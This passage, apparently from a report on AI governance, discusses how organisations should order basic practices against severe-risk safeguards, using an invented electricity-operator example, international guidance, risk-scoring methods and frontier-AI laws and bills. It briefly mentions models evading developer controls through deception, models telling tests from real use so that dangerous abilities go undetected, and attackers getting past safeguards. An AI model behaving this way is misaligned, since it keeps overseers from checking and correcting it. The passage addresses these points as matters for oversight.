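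Doing the basics and the safeguard at the same time requires enough staff. If one team splits its time evenly, it finishes the basics in month 24 and the safeguard in month 30, which is as late as if it had done the basics first. To finish the safeguard sooner, a single team has to put it first, which delays finishing the basics until month 30. That delay also harms people, such as applicants whom a biased hiring tool rejects in the meantime. The operator may do better to hire outside help for the bias tests than to delay either job.

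The operator could also keep an engineer in charge of the switches until the safeguard is ready. The operator could then do all the basics first and lose only six months of the tool's benefits. But the engineer has to exercise real control. If tired staff approve every recommendation without checking it, the tool effectively runs the network before anyone has decided that it should.

### When a deployer can leave a risk to others

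An insurer that uses a chatbot to summarise claims can reasonably focus on privacy, accuracy and fair treatment of customers, and leave the underlying model's supplier and regulators to deal with the risk that someone misuses the model to develop bioweapons.

Doing the basics first works best when the developer keeps control of the model. O'Brien and colleagues list what a developer can do when customers reach the model through its service: block users, limit how often they use the model, remove features, ban certain uses or shut the model down. They consider these measures largely unenforceable for open-source models, which people can run on their own computers. A deployer that runs such a model itself, or retrains it for a dangerous field such as virology, takes on some of the responsibility it could otherwise leave to the developer.

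The electricity operator can't hand over the risk of a blackout in the same way, because that risk comes from its own use of the model. The developer's precautions could even add to the risk, since the model can't reroute power if the developer shuts it down overnight. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to agree on such measures with customers in advance and to define fallbacks. In one of their scenarios, a developer restricts a model for everyone except pre-approved customers in safety-critical sectors such as energy. The operator should ask for pre-approval and still practise running the network without the model.

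Leaving a risk to a supplier also assumes that the supplier is managing it, but frontier developers' frameworks have serious gaps. One insurer can't close them, though it can choose a supplier with a better record and report any dangerous behaviour it sees. A government department that buys AI for thousands of staff has more bargaining power, so it has less excuse not to ask what the supplier has done about the risk.

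### Conditions for putting the basics first

A basic practice should come first if the safeguard against a severe risk would fail without it, or if it reduces that risk directly. Basic security often qualifies because it stops most of the attacks that security agencies see. Other basics can come first if they have a firm end date that leaves enough time to put the safeguard in place before the earliest date the hazard could plausibly arrive. Without an end date, routine work could delay the safeguard indefinitely. Doing the basics first also makes sense if the company can hold the hazard back until the safeguard works, or if it has no severe risk of its own to manage.

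In the uncertain version of the operator's case, the hazard could arrive in month 12 and the safeguard takes 18 months to build, so no order of work guarantees that the safeguard will be ready in time. The operator should complete the three months of prerequisites, start on the safeguard immediately afterwards, and keep an engineer in control of the switches until the safeguard works. The company-wide policy can proceed at its own pace, provided it doesn't take staff away from the safeguard.

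## How should severity decide the order of work?

An organisation should examine its most severe risks first and reserve part of its budget for the gravest credible ones. The rest of the budget should also depend on how likely each harm is and how much a safeguard would reduce it. International guidance has advised companies since 2011 to begin with their most severe harms, but common scoring methods often produce a different order.

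### A rule from human rights

The clearest rule is Principle 24 of the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). Under it, a company that can't address all its harms at once should begin with those that are most severe or that a delay would make impossible to put right. The principles apply to businesses of every size, but they create no new obligations in international law.

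The commentary on Principle 14 defines the severity of a harm by its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it reaches) and its irremediable character (the limit on restoring victims to their earlier situation). A blackout that kills hospital patients is severe on all three counts.

An everyday AI error can be severe too. Suppose the electricity operator's billing tool wrongly cuts off a household where someone depends on a ventilator. The error affects one family, but the harm is grave and permanent. Under Principle 24, the operator should deal with this error before thousands of small overcharges that it can refund.

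The United Nations treats severity as relative to a company's other harms, so the rule doesn't require every company to start with catastrophic risks. An insurer that uses a chatbot to summarise claims might start with faulty summaries that lead it to refuse to cover urgent medical treatment. A frontier AI developer would start with the risk that its models could contribute to mass casualties.

This is nearly the opposite of staging work by readiness. Companies still need a policy commitment and processes for finding harms, but the principles don't require them to reach a level of maturity before working on severe harms. Companies should start looking for harms as early as possible in a new activity and budget enough to respond effectively. The United Nations also states that doing good elsewhere does not offset a failure to respect human rights. That rules out the compensatory scoring in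 many AI maturity models, at least for human rights harms.

However, Principle 24 does not mention probability. Read literally, it would put an almost impossible catastrophe ahead of a serious harm that happens every week. It also applies only to harms a company has already identified, so an operator that has never examined its rerouting tool could follow the rule and still miss the blackout.

### Likelihood, ease and when to stop

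The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published guidance on AI on 19 February 2026 to help companies apply its general standards for multinational enterprises, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The guidance uses the same three elements of severity but ranks harms by severity and likelihood together, following the OECD's general guidance of 2018. Under this approach, a company should deal with its most significant harms first and then with lesser ones.

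The OECD also says that a company facing both a rare, very severe risk and a common, mild one should monitor both and be ready to respond to whichever it considers more significant at the time. This leaves the company to decide which risk comes first, although the OECD expects it to have a credible process and to set targets with dates. The OECD also encourages companies to publish their reasons.

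For companies with too many AI systems to study closely, the OECD suggests a short questionnaire on every new system and a deeper assessment of any that show signs of high risk. Its examples of high-risk uses include critical infrastructure, so the questionnaire should flag the rerouting tool in its first week. OECD Watch, a network of civil-society groups, was disappointed that the final guidance did not identify AI's many risks to people and the environment. A company that relies on the guidance alone may leave some of these risks out of its questionnaire.

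NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework, calls for giving the highest risks the most urgent attention and the most thorough treatment. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that lists specific tasks, tells organisations to start measuring with the most significant risks. For deciding which risks to treat first, however, it adds "available resources or methods" to impact and likelihood. It makes sense not to spend money where nothing works, but the added factor also brings ease of treatment back into the ranking. An operator could put off its failover plan on the grounds that it has nobody to write one.

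NIST suggests that a system may deserve lower priority at first if it interacts only with other computers and learned from data about the physical environment. This rule of thumb could mislead the operator. The rerouting tool fits that description well once it takes over the switches, so its priority could fall just as it becomes dangerous. Under another NIST rule, the tool deserves higher priority because its outputs affect people indirectly. NIST also warns that systems with no human users can still have consequences for safety.

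The two organisations also differ on when to stop. The OECD tells companies to stop development and deployment when significant harm is imminent or severe harm is already occurring. NIST uses both conditions and adds a third, that "catastrophic risks are present". Suppose the rerouting tool works well today but has no failover plan. The operator could keep using it under the OECD's rule until a failure was close, but might have to stop now under NIST's. The operator would still decide what counts as catastrophic, because NIST's framework sets no acceptable level of risk.

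NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). According to the notice on the framework, the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. None of those subjects affects the rule on stopping.

### Four rankings of the same three measures

Suppose the electricity operator has $5 million a year for AI safeguards and three measures to choose from. Measure A checks bills before they go out. Measure B pays people to review the applications that the hiring tool rejects. Measure C is a failover system for the rerouting tool, which has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a blackout that costs $10 billion. C would cut that chance by 40%, so the average loss it avoids each year, in millions of dollars, is

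0.4 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 4.

All the figures in the example are invented. The table gives them in millions of dollars a year.

| Measure | Cost | Average loss from the risk | Loss avoided | Loss avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: check bills | 0.2 | 2 | 1.6 | 8 |
| B: review rejected applications | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| C: failover system | 5 | 10 | 4 | 0.8 |

The operator could start with the easiest work, the largest average loss, the best return per dollar, or the most severe harm. The last column shows how each rule would perform if the blackout were a tenth as likely.

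| Ranking rule | Measures funded | Cost | Loss avoided | Loss avoided if the blackout is a tenth as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest first | A and B | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Largest average loss first | C | 5 | 4 | 2.6 (funds A and B instead) |
| Best return per dollar first | A and B | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Most severe harm first | C | 5 | 4 | 0.4 |

Ranking by return per dollar gives the same result here as doing the easiest work first, even though it sounds like the most careful method. The operator buys A and B, has $3.8 million left, and can't afford C. If unspent money goes back to head office and nothing else changes, C stays unfunded every year, and the operator has postponed its gravest risk indefinitely without using a maturity model. Funding C alone would avoid $4 million a year, compared with $2.6 million for A and B.

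A slightly larger budget would be better than either choice. With another $0.2 million, the operator could fund A and C and avoid $5.6 million. With another $1.2 million, it could fund all three and avoid $6.6 million. A board that sees only a ranked list cut off at the last affordable item won't know how little more money it would take to move the cutoff.

However, C costs $5 million a year and avoids only $4 million in losses. The operator would do better to fund A and B if it could spend the leftover $3.8 million on something just as useful, such as repairing power lines. The case for C would then depend on harms that the $10 billion figure leaves out, such as deaths. If those harms made the blackout as bad as a $15 billion loss, C would avoid the equivalent of $6 million a year, which is more than it costs.

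The ranking also depends on whose losses the operator counts. If the company is worth $2 billion, a $10 billion blackout bankrupts it and other people bear the remaining $8 billion. C therefore saves its shareholders only $0.8 million a year. An operator that ranked safeguards by its own losses would undervalue those that prevent the largest disasters. To address this, the United Nations requires companies to consider risks to the people they affect as well as risks to themselves.

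### If the operator can buy part of C

Ranking by return per dollar works much better when the operator can buy a safeguard in parts. After buying A and B, the operator could spend the remaining $3.8 million on 76% of C. If that gave 76% of C's protection, it would avoid about $3 million, bringing the total avoided to $5.6 million. No other way of spending the $5 million would avoid more.

Mathematicians call this kind of choice the knapsack problem. Taking the best value per dollar first always gives the highest total if every item can be divided, but it can leave out a large and valuable item if items must be taken whole. A buyer can guarantee at least half of the best possible total by comparing the total from the ranked list with the value of the best single item that fits the budget, and taking whichever is larger. In the operator's case, this method leads to choosing C.

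In practice, part of a safeguard doesn't always provide a proportional share of the benefit. The operator might protect one substation at a time, starting with those that supply hospitals, and get most of the benefit early. But if the missing 24% is the part that hands control back to an engineer, the rest may be useless. The operator should ask its engineers for the smallest version that would work on its own. If there isn't one, it can carry the $3.8 million over and buy the whole system in the second year.

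### If the blackout is less likely

At a tenth of the original probability, C avoids only $0.4 million a year for its $5 million. Putting severity first is then the worst of the four rules by a wide margin, because it takes no account of the change. C alone beats A and B together only if the yearly chance of a blackout is above

2.6 / (0.4 × 10,000) = 0.065%,

or about once in 1,500 years. Nobody has anything like that much experience with AI tools that reroute power. One engineer might put the chance at 0.1% and another at 0.05%, and neither could prove the other wrong, yet the two estimates lead to opposite decisions.

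The operator should therefore give its board a range rather than a single figure. If the range includes the tipping point, the next step is to narrow it. A few weeks of simulated failures would cost far less than C and might show that the tool fails much more often than expected.

### How scoring tools misplace severe risks

Instead of estimating probabilities or losses, many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with categories of likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a priority, usually shown by a colour. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that national and international standards had encouraged the use of these matrices, but that little rigorous research showed whether they improved decisions.

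One fault is that the categories are coarse. If the top severity category starts at $100 million, a $100 million loss and a $10 billion blackout go in the same row, although the blackout costs a hundred times more. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested a matrix on Canadian data about twelve infections that can spread through blood transfusions. When they multiplied frequency by severity, risks in the "low" category differed by a factor of 1,000.

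A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Vatanpour and colleagues explain an example from Cox in which severe events are rarer than mild ones, so that

frequency = *z* − severity.

Suppose that *z* is 0.75, that both scales run from 0 to 1, and that anything above 0.5 counts as high. A risk with severity 0.7 and frequency 0.05 has one high rating, so the matrix labels it medium. Its severity times its frequency is 0.035. A risk with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 has two low ratings, so the matrix labels it low, but its product is 0.14, four times as large. The same reversal happens for every pair of medium and low risks on this line, so a manager who followed the matrix would do worse than one who picked at random.

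In this example, the matrix gives the rare, severe risk too much priority, so the error doesn't always work against severe risks. The example also depends on a particular pattern in the data. Severe infections were rarer in the blood data, with a correlation of −0.81, but the real infections did not produce a reversal, so Vatanpour and colleagues had to generate extra data points from the trend to get one. They conclude that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them.

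Their data also show why a low score doesn't always justify spending less. HIV scored 0.1 and the much milder Epstein-Barr virus scored 90, because HIV was extremely rare in donated blood. They think the highest risk categories were empty because blood services had concentrated on the most extreme risks. A manager who cut HIV screening because HIV scored low would bring the danger back. The electricity operator could make the same mistake if it took its engineers off the switches because the network had never had an AI-caused blackout.

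Engineers often use failure mode and effects analysis. They list the ways a product can fail and rate each from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how often it happens) and for detection (how hard it is to catch in time). They then multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. But the ratings only put failures in order, and multiplying them treats a severity of 10 as twice as bad as a severity of 5 when it might be thousands of times worse.

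In 2019 the American and German car-industry associations replaced this number in their joint handbook with a priority of high, medium or low, which engineers look up in a table. The table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. The following ratings for the electricity operator are invented.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number | Priority in the 2019 table |
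|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouting tool blacks out a city | 10 | 2 | 7 | 140 | High |
| Billing tool overcharges customers | 4 | 7 | 6 | 168 | Medium |

The operator would fix the bills first under the old method but start with the blackout under the new one. The table still depends on someone's estimate of probability. A failure with the lowest occurrence rating gets a low priority even if its severity is 10. That may be reasonable for a brake part with decades of test data, but it is risky for a new AI system whose engineers have never seen it fail.

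### A limit on spending for tiny probabilities

A severity-first rule can also waste a great deal of money. Suppose a consultant tells the operator that its rerouting tool has a one-in-a-million chance each year of setting off a global disaster that costs $100 trillion. The average loss is $100 million a year, ten times the blackout's. If the true chance is one in a billion, the average loss falls to $100,000 a year. Nobody could tell those two probabilities apart, and a strict severity-first rule would put the disaster at the top of the list in both cases. Under that rule, someone could redirect the whole budget by describing a worse disaster, however unlikely it was.

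A company can prevent this by limiting what it spends on risks whose probability nobody can estimate. The operator might set the limit at 5% of its budget, or $250,000 a year, and use the money to find out whether there is any credible way the tool could cause the disaster. If engineers can describe each step and show that some of the steps are possible, the operator moves the risk to the main budget, where it competes with the others for funding. If they can't, the operator has lost at most $250,000 a year. The limit would not apply to the blackout, because engineers know how networks fail and can test the tool in a simulator.

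Any such percentage is arbitrary, but it should be much higher for a frontier developer. Its models are far closer to causing a catastrophe than a rerouting tool is, and few outsiders have the access to study them. A limit could also let managers keep an expensive risk out of the main budget by calling it speculative. Someone who doesn't control the budget should decide which risks count as speculative, and the company should publish the reasons.

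### People whom AI is harming now

If the operator funds only C, customers keep getting wrong bills and the hiring tool keeps rejecting people unfairly. There is a 99% chance that the blackout would not have happened within ten years even without C, in which case the operator will have spent $50 million without preventing anything.

Putting severity first can still mean dealing with present harms first. Principle 24 covers both actual and potential harms, and a present harm can be the most severe, as with the household that loses power to its ventilator. Under a separate United Nations rule, Principle 22, a company that has caused harm should help put it right, so the operator can't use its work on the power network as a reason to put off helping rejected applicants.

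The operator can also stop a present harm without paying for a full remedy. It could turn off the hiring tool and have people read the applications until it can afford B. The staff time would probably cost less than $1 million a year if the company hires only a few dozen people. Measure A costs $0.2 million and avoids eight times that amount in harm, so any sensible rule would include it before long.

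These replies don't remove the conflict when the budget really is fixed. People who care equally about both groups can still disagree about how much certain, moderate harm to some should count against a small chance of death for many. A company that spends its whole budget on one group will find that hard to justify to the other. Reserving a share for severe risks and spending the rest where it avoids the most loss per dollar is easier to defend, provided the company can carry unspent reserves over from year to year. If the operator reserved $2.5 million a year and couldn't carry it over, it could never buy C.

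### Severe risks with no safeguard yet

Money spent on a severe risk achieves nothing if no available measure reduces it. In the calculation for C, the loss avoided depends on the 40% reduction. If that figure were zero, the spending would avoid no loss, however large the blackout. Loss of control over a very capable model may currently be such a risk. A developer that put its whole safety budget into an unproven control method could end up with neither control nor ordinary protections.

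The first step in such a case is research, which usually costs much less than a full safeguard. Suppose a $0.5 million study has a one-in-five chance of finding a way to build C for half the price. If it succeeds, C will cost $2.5 million a year and avoid $4 million, a net gain of $1.5 million, and the operator could afford all three measures for $3.7 million. The study's average gain is a fifth of $1.5 million, or $0.3 million a year, so it would pay for itself in under two years. The operator could fund it with the money left after A and B, so no one harmed today would have to wait.

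Research should also cover risks that nobody can measure yet. NIST points out that being unable to measure a risk doesn't make it high or low. It asks organisations to record these risks and consider other ways of tracking them, so that they aren't treated as zero.

But research can become another way of postponing the work, because there is always more to learn. A study needs a question, a budget and an end date early enough to leave time to build whatever it recommends. The company should also decide in advance what it will do if the study finds nothing. In that case, the electricity operator can keep its engineers at the switches. A frontier developer has a harder choice, but the OECD suggests that a company that isn't confident it can safely train a model at the planned scale could train a smaller or weaker one first.

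## Which rules make severe-risk work start on time?

Severe-risk work is most likely to start on time when it has its own start date and staff, and when the risky system can't go live until the work is finished. Organisations can add these rules to a maturity model without dropping its basic practices. Most of the rules have been used in other fields, but little of the evidence for them comes from AI governance. Existing law mainly requires frontier developers to assess severe risks and publish plans for them, and rarely specifies when they must start building a particular safeguard.

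### A minimum score for severe risks

Under a minimum-score rule, an organisation's overall level can't be higher than its level on any severe risk:

overall level = the lower of (level from the average, lowest level on a severe risk).

Under a required minimum, the electricity operator that scored 80 without a failover plan would drop from level 4 to level 1, and better privacy reviews would not raise it again. Australia's Essential Eight sets a minimum for all its strategies, and the Pentagon's CMMC sets one for its more heavily weighted requirements.

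The Australian figures suggest that a minimum should cover only a few items. In 2025, an average of 55% of government bodies reached level 2 on any one strategy. If results on the eight strategies were unrelated, fewer than 1% of bodies would have reached level 2 on all of them, but 22% did, so the same bodies tend to do well throughout. The other 78% were all below level 2 overall, whether they had missed one strategy or eight, so a board learns more from a minimum that covers only two or three severe risks.

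The rule reveals gaps but does not necessarily close them. The share of Australian bodies at level 2 overall rose only slightly between 2022 and 2025, although the requirements became stricter over that period. The rule also fails if the organisation can declare a severe risk irrelevant, so someone outside the team should approve the list of severe risks, and the inventory should record the worst credible failure of each AI system.

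### Reserved staff and budget

A low score doesn't free anyone to do the missing work, but a reserve does. If a safeguard needs *W* units of work, the team can do *C* units a week, and the safeguard must be ready in *T* weeks, the share to reserve is

*W* / (*C* × *T*).

A team that does 10 units of work a week and has 20 weeks to finish a 50-unit failover plan needs to reserve a quarter of its capacity for that work. If it reserved only a fifth, it would finish the plan five weeks late, even if none of the reserved capacity went to other work.

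Anthropic recently freed staff for security by delaying pre-training of its next model. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company postponed it by at least six weeks, until January. It moved more people to security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This suggests that a shortage of staff time had held the security work back. But the total includes issues of every size, so it doesn't show how much the most serious risk fell.

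That was a single decision, and Anthropic's public safety roadmap is non-binding. A standing reserve would need a rule about who can reassign its staff. Managers can also meet a percentage target by relabelling routine updates as severe-risk work. Cheating is harder if the organisation reserves named people for a named safeguard and requires the board's consent to reassign them. Once the safeguard works, most of those people can return to other tasks.

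### Counting back from the hazard

An organisation can work out the latest safe start date by subtracting from the hazard's date everything that has to happen before it:

latest start = *h* − *L* − *t* − *m*.

Here *h* is the earliest plausible date of the hazard, *L* is the safeguard's lead time, *t* is the time for an independent test, and *m* is a margin for overruns. Suppose the rerouting tool could take over the switches in month 30. If the failover system takes 18 months to build and three to test, and the operator allows nine for overruns, work has to start today. A planner who forgot the test and the margin would start in month 12, and any overrun would make the safeguard late.

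Cryptographers use a similar rule, which the mathematician Michele Mosca proposed for deciding when to prepare for quantum computers that could break today's encryption. An organisation adds the years its data must stay secret to the years it needs to replace its encryption. If the total is longer than the number of years until such a computer exists, some of the data is already at risk.

That estimate can change quickly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. An organisation that had counted back from a distant date might then find that it should already have started. It therefore makes sense to recalculate every quarter, let any engineer bring the date forward, and require outside approval to push it back.

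A deadline can slip without consequences if missing it doesn't halt anything, as the Pentagon's repeated delays to CMMC show. A deployer can prevent this by not introducing a hazard until its safeguard is in place. If the failover system is six months late, the tool takes over the switches six months later. Anthropic has adopted a version of this rule for its next model. The Straits Times reports that the company will delay pre-training further if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security progress by January.

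### Writing the next level's safeguards early

For a frontier developer, the hazard arrives roughly when a model reaches the next capability threshold. If a rule only required the developer to specify safeguards "before the trigger", it could comply by specifying them the day before, with all the building still to do. The specification has to be ready at least one lead time before the threshold. Otherwise the developer has to stop at the threshold, as Anthropic promised to do in 2023 and OpenAI promised for its "Critical" level.

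Events in 2025 give this rule some support. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the safeguards on new models when tests could not rule out help with biological weapons. All three already had frameworks linking dangerous abilities to stronger protection, so they had a plan to follow. But safeguards may still be weak once in place. In tests the report describes, sophisticated attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time.

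According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI now argue for a stronger rule, with shared limits under which labs prove that their safeguards work before crossing the next threshold.

Any of these rules can fail if the trigger never goes off. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. As a backstop, a developer could also set a date on which the stronger safeguards take effect unless it can show they are unnecessary. This could waste money if progress slows, but the developer wouldn't have to rely on one test.

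The specification should be detailed enough for engineers to start work. It should name the attacker to stop, the test to pass, the person responsible and the time needed, rather than just call for "robust security". The developer can revise the details as it learns more, provided it keeps the date.

### A release gate outside the product team

A release gate is a rule that a system can't go live until a particular person or body approves it. At the electricity operator, the approver could be the head of the control room or an outside inspector, but not the manager whose bonus depends on launching the tool.

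The effect of a review requirement depends on what happens when the evaluator runs out of time. Suppose an evaluator can complete four reviews a quarter and developers submit six models. If models cannot be released without approval, the backlog grows by two each quarter, but if no answer counts as approval, two models are released without review. A proposed US testing requirement has the same problem, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes when it argues that the requirement would bind only in proportion to the capacity of CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre. The institute adds that with only about five frontier labs, government testers could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch.

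OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that internal standards can stop a release, although the people who applied them worked for the company. But good figures on common harms can mislead whoever approves a release, as they misled BP's executives before the Texas City explosion. Approvers need separate evidence about the worst possible failure, and for a frontier model, approval should also be required for use inside the company.

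*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the Trump administration and AI company leaders set deadlines for four central goals of a nonbinding accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. They are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. Because the deadlines are short, it will soon be clear whether the companies keep their promises, but the auditors will only be able to advise unless they can delay a release.

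### What the law requires now

Three laws make developers of the most advanced models address severe risks however mature the rest of their governance is.

| Law | Main duties on severe risk | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models for systemic risks, reduce those risks, secure the models and report serious incidents | Duties apply since August 2025; the Commission can enforce them since August 2026 |
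| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk; report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that don't sign the Code must still comply with the Act. The chapter covers models that pose systemic risks, currently those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

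The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that developers following the Code must assess each systemic risk before release against tiers they set in advance. They must work out how far their safeguards reduce the risk, and they must leave a safety margin for gaps in testing. Lighter evaluations run from the model's conception until after its release. Developers assess each risk separately, so strong results on one can't make up for weak results on another the way they could in an average score.

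California's law gives developers more freedom to set their own thresholds but requires them to follow the frameworks they publish. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These duties apply mainly to large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that under both state laws, a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls can count as a critical incident. A large developer therefore can't postpone work on loss of control to a later maturity level.

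New York's RAISE Act is similar. Before the bill became law, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that it would require large developers to publish their policies for assessing and reducing risk, along with their security measures. The final law gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around implementing and publishing safety frameworks. But California doesn't require a developer to specify its next safeguards by a particular date. A developer whose framework allows a late start can start late and still obey the law. Neither state law sets a deadline for the electricity operator, because both apply to developers of frontier models. The AI Act covers high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure under separate rules.

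### Amodei's plan

The rules described so far are meant to get safeguards ready sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed delaying the hazard as well, by slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up".

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises the five principles for legislation in the CEO's November plan. Companies would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test it, and the government could block both commercial releases and internal training. Evaluators inside each company would have access similar to an employee's. Companies would have to wait before using a new model to help build its successors, and the law would moderate the pace of progress across the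 industry.

The plan's release gate covers internal use, where automated AI research would happen. Amodei says Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. It has also adopted a 14-day waiting period, shorter than the 60 to 90 days he recommends for the industry.

The waiting period may slow progress less than expected. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers kept working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly behind. Amodei had hoped to gain an extra year or two. The simulated delays depend on one forecasting model's assumptions, but even a short wait would give evaluators time to finish testing before internal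 use began.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture". He argues that large labs can absorb its fixed costs but firms with many small custom models can't. VandeHei and Allen note that AI safety advocates disagree, saying small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. A law could meet part of Sacks's objection by exempting models with no plausible route to severe harm, but someone would have to check which models qualify.

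Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but adds that liability isn't enough on its own. It is weakest for disasters that would bankrupt the company.

### The three bills in Congress

Three bills would turn some of these ideas into federal law. Hashim and colleagues compare them, and consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest.

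| Bill | Who tests models | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Block unacceptably dangerous releases and limit the growth of capabilities |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Require approval before any advanced model's release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |

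Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after it became law. If that happened in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by less than a quarter of those 18 months.

The wait exists because the government has to hire evaluators and write standards before it can apply them. The bill would also give the Commerce Secretary, almost immediately, emergency powers to halt a model. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes these as targeted powers for serious and immediate danger. Putting them first sensibly orders the work by severity. But if the evaluators inside companies arrive 18 months later, officials may not learn of a danger in time to use the powers.

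Congress could start a few severe-risk measures sooner. For example, it might require incident reports and allow evaluators into the five or so largest labs within 90 days, and leave detailed standards until later. This would strain a small agency, so the first evaluators would need to concentrate on the most capable models.

The bills may all fail. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto anything that passed.

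### Signs of postponement

A board can look for postponement before a deadline passes by tracking the age of the oldest severe risk without a funded safeguard, the number of slipped dates, the share of effort that goes to severe risks, and any trigger that managers have raised.

The table gives invented figures for the electricity operator, which records the rerouting tool's blackout risk at the end of month 1. At that point, the operator's rule is to have a failover system in place before the tool controls more than one substation.

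| | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maturity score out of 100 | 45 | 58 | 70 | 80 |
| Age of oldest unfunded severe risk, in months | 5 | 11 | 17 | 23 |
| Slipped severe-risk dates so far | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Share of effort on severe risks in the past six months | 12% | 9% | 6% | 4% |
| Substations allowed without a failover system | 1 | 1 | 5 | 20 |

The maturity score rises throughout, so a board that saw only the first row would be pleased. By month 12, however, the risk is six months older than it was at month 6, a date has slipped and the share of effort has fallen. Managers raise the limit to five shortly before the tool connects to its second substation, and later raise it to 20. They may have good technical reasons, but given the timing, the board should ask what they are.

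Suppose the team has ten people, who provide 60 person-months of work every half-year, and designing the failover system takes 36 person-months. On these figures, if all the severe-risk effort goes into the design, the team has done 18.6 person-months of it by month 24. At the latest rate of 2.4 per half-year, the rest would take more than three and a half years. Nobody has yet funded construction. If the board had reserved a quarter of the team for this work from month 12, the design would have been finished in month 22.

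Each sign can mislead. A manager can reset a risk's age by splitting the risk in two or approving a token budget, so only funding for the whole safeguard should count. A team may have no slipped dates because it never set any. The share of effort should fall once the safeguards are working, and a developer may raise a trigger because it has learned that the old one was too cautious. No study has established what level of any sign should cause alarm. A reasonable rule would be for the board to investigate when two signs worsen for two periods in a row.

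### A small deployer

An insurer with 40 staff and a chatbot that summarises claims can take a day to list its AI tools and identify the worst credible result of each. It doesn't need a reserved budget or a release committee. If a faulty summary could delay urgent medical treatment, a person should read those claims in full from the start. The insurer should also know how to switch the chatbot off and carry on without it.

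After that, the firm can work on privacy, accuracy and fairness in any order. It should ask the question again when a tool gains new powers, such as rejecting claims by itself, or when it changes supplier. A firm this small risks copying a large company's programme and spending its few hours on documents.

### A large deployer in a critical sector

The electricity operator needs nearly all the rules. In the first month, it should search the company for tools that could cause a severe failure, name someone responsible for the rerouting tool, and set a schedule by counting back from the planned handover of the switches. It can then reserve the staff the schedule requires, while everyone else continues with the inventory, the bias tests and the privacy reviews.

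The head of the control room should decide whether to approve the launch, after an outside engineer has tested the failover system. Until the launch is approved, an engineer keeps control of the switches. The board should see the four signs every quarter, next to the maturity score. The operator could also give its planned dates to the energy regulator, and would then have to explain any delay to someone with no interest in an early launch.

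A hospital group or a bank could use the same programme for different failures. Each should apply the minimum score only to the few risks that could kill people or shut down an essential service, because a longer list would again compete with the basics.

### A frontier developer

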